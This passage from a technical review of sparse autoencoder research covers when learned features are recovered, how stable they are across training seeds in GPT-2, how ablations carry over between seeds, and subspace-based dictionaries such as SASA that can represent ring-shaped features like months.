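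(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Vz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z whose active atoms all come from two codes observed in the data. This is easier to satisfy than low coherence, because atoms that never occur in the same pair of codes can overlap freely. The paper also assumes that no two atoms always appear together, which rules out cases such as a dog's head and fur if every image shows both.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) summarises two other results. The first proves that features are recovered when they are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive inner product. The second relies on an approximate training loss that is valid only if the features are sparse enough. In language models, the directions of related concepts often have positive inner products, as those of warmth and empathy do in Qwen3-8B, so the first result doesn't cover them.

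### Features that reappear and features that don't

Comparing two runs reveals little about any one feature, because a match may be due to chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and a different starting point. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

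Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and did not require the encoder directions to match.

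The type of autoencoder also matters:

| | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. Brzozowski and Chung point out that Song and colleagues reported the opposite, and that differences in the number of dead atoms may partly explain the disagreement.

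Longer training reduced the share of unstable atoms at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the remaining atoms could still score highly, so a convincing description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

Unstable features seem to matter little individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind at random and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing stable features did more damage, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

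Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that had proved reproducible. They pooled the features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the most stable. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, so less stable features may still be useful for reconstruction. The method requires several full training runs to produce one dictionary.

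### A direction or a subspace

Atoms that differ between runs might still span the same subspace. For example, if a network spreads several features over a plane, different runs may produce different atoms within that plane, much as PCA's components rotate when their variances are nearly equal.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on data built from 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered these in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane. The atoms learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time and did not match the true features well.

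In GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable atoms was about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable atoms from one run also described those from other runs well. This supports the idea of a shared subspace, but two random subspaces that each cover 60% of a layer already have an average squared cosine of 0.6, so a fair test has to show more overlap than that. The difference in effective dimension may also partly reflect the number of atoms, because there are about a fifth as many unstable atoms as stable ones, and small sets of random directions have a lower effective dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have not shown that all instability arises from a shared subspace.

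Features from two seeds can match in direction but still affect the model's output differently when removed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model and, in a separate test, removed the matching feature found by another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second dictionary's atoms were random.

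The failures occur because two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. The squared difference between what they contribute at the layer, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the atoms, ρ is the cosine of their strengths across the image patches, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those strengths. If c is 0.95, ρ is 0.8 and r is 1, the result is 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the effect. A comparison of atoms alone would count this pair as an excellent match.

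Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary, which almost never worked for pairs with weak matches. This does not rule out shared subspaces, because rotated atoms would give the same result. Suppose one run represents a plane with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Removing (1, 0) from the first run deletes only the horizontal part of each activation. The second run's atoms each contribute along a diagonal, and no fixed weighting of those contributions isolates the horizontal part for every activation. However, removing both atoms has exactly the same effect in either run. A better test of the subspace account would therefore remove whole groups of features.

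*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) makes such groups the basic unit of the dictionary. The paper starts from evidence that some features need several dimensions. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts.

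An ordinary autoencoder has to break such a ring into pieces. If only one atom may be active, with a non-negative strength, 12 evenly spaced atoms leave an error of up to sin 15°, or 26% of the activation's length. Reducing the error to 5% takes 63 atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version: for a feature with d dimensions and length t, and at most k active atoms, where k is less than d, the number of atoms needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

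(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

If d atoms can be active at once, d atoms are enough to represent a d-dimensional feature (or 2d if strengths can't be negative). But a penalty on the sum of the strengths still favors extra atoms. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular atoms needs strengths that add up to 1.41, while an extra atom pointing straight at it needs only 1. These extra atoms could be unstable, because different runs could place them at different points on the ring.

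Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, replaces each atom with a small group of directions. It keeps only the few groups with the largest total strength and sets the rest to zero, but every direction in an active group can be used. A penalty removes dimensions that a group doesn't need. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 ordinary features that responded to the names of months, but only eight SASA groups, and the main group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. In tests on GPT-2 with matched budgets, SASA had less absorption than ordinary autoencoders but reconstructed the activations less well.

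Groups of directions would explain instability only where the unstable atoms are pieces of the same feature, such as a ring of months, which needs two dimensions. The unstable features in GPT-2 cover more than half of the layer and mostly respond to unrelated details of spelling and punctuation, so many of them probably don't belong to such a ring. SASA's main results also concern absorption rather than agreement between seeds. Training it from several random starts and measuring the principal angles between matched groups would show whether the groups are more reproducible than single atoms. The angles would be informative because each group spans only a few dimensions, unlike a whole overcomplete dictionary.
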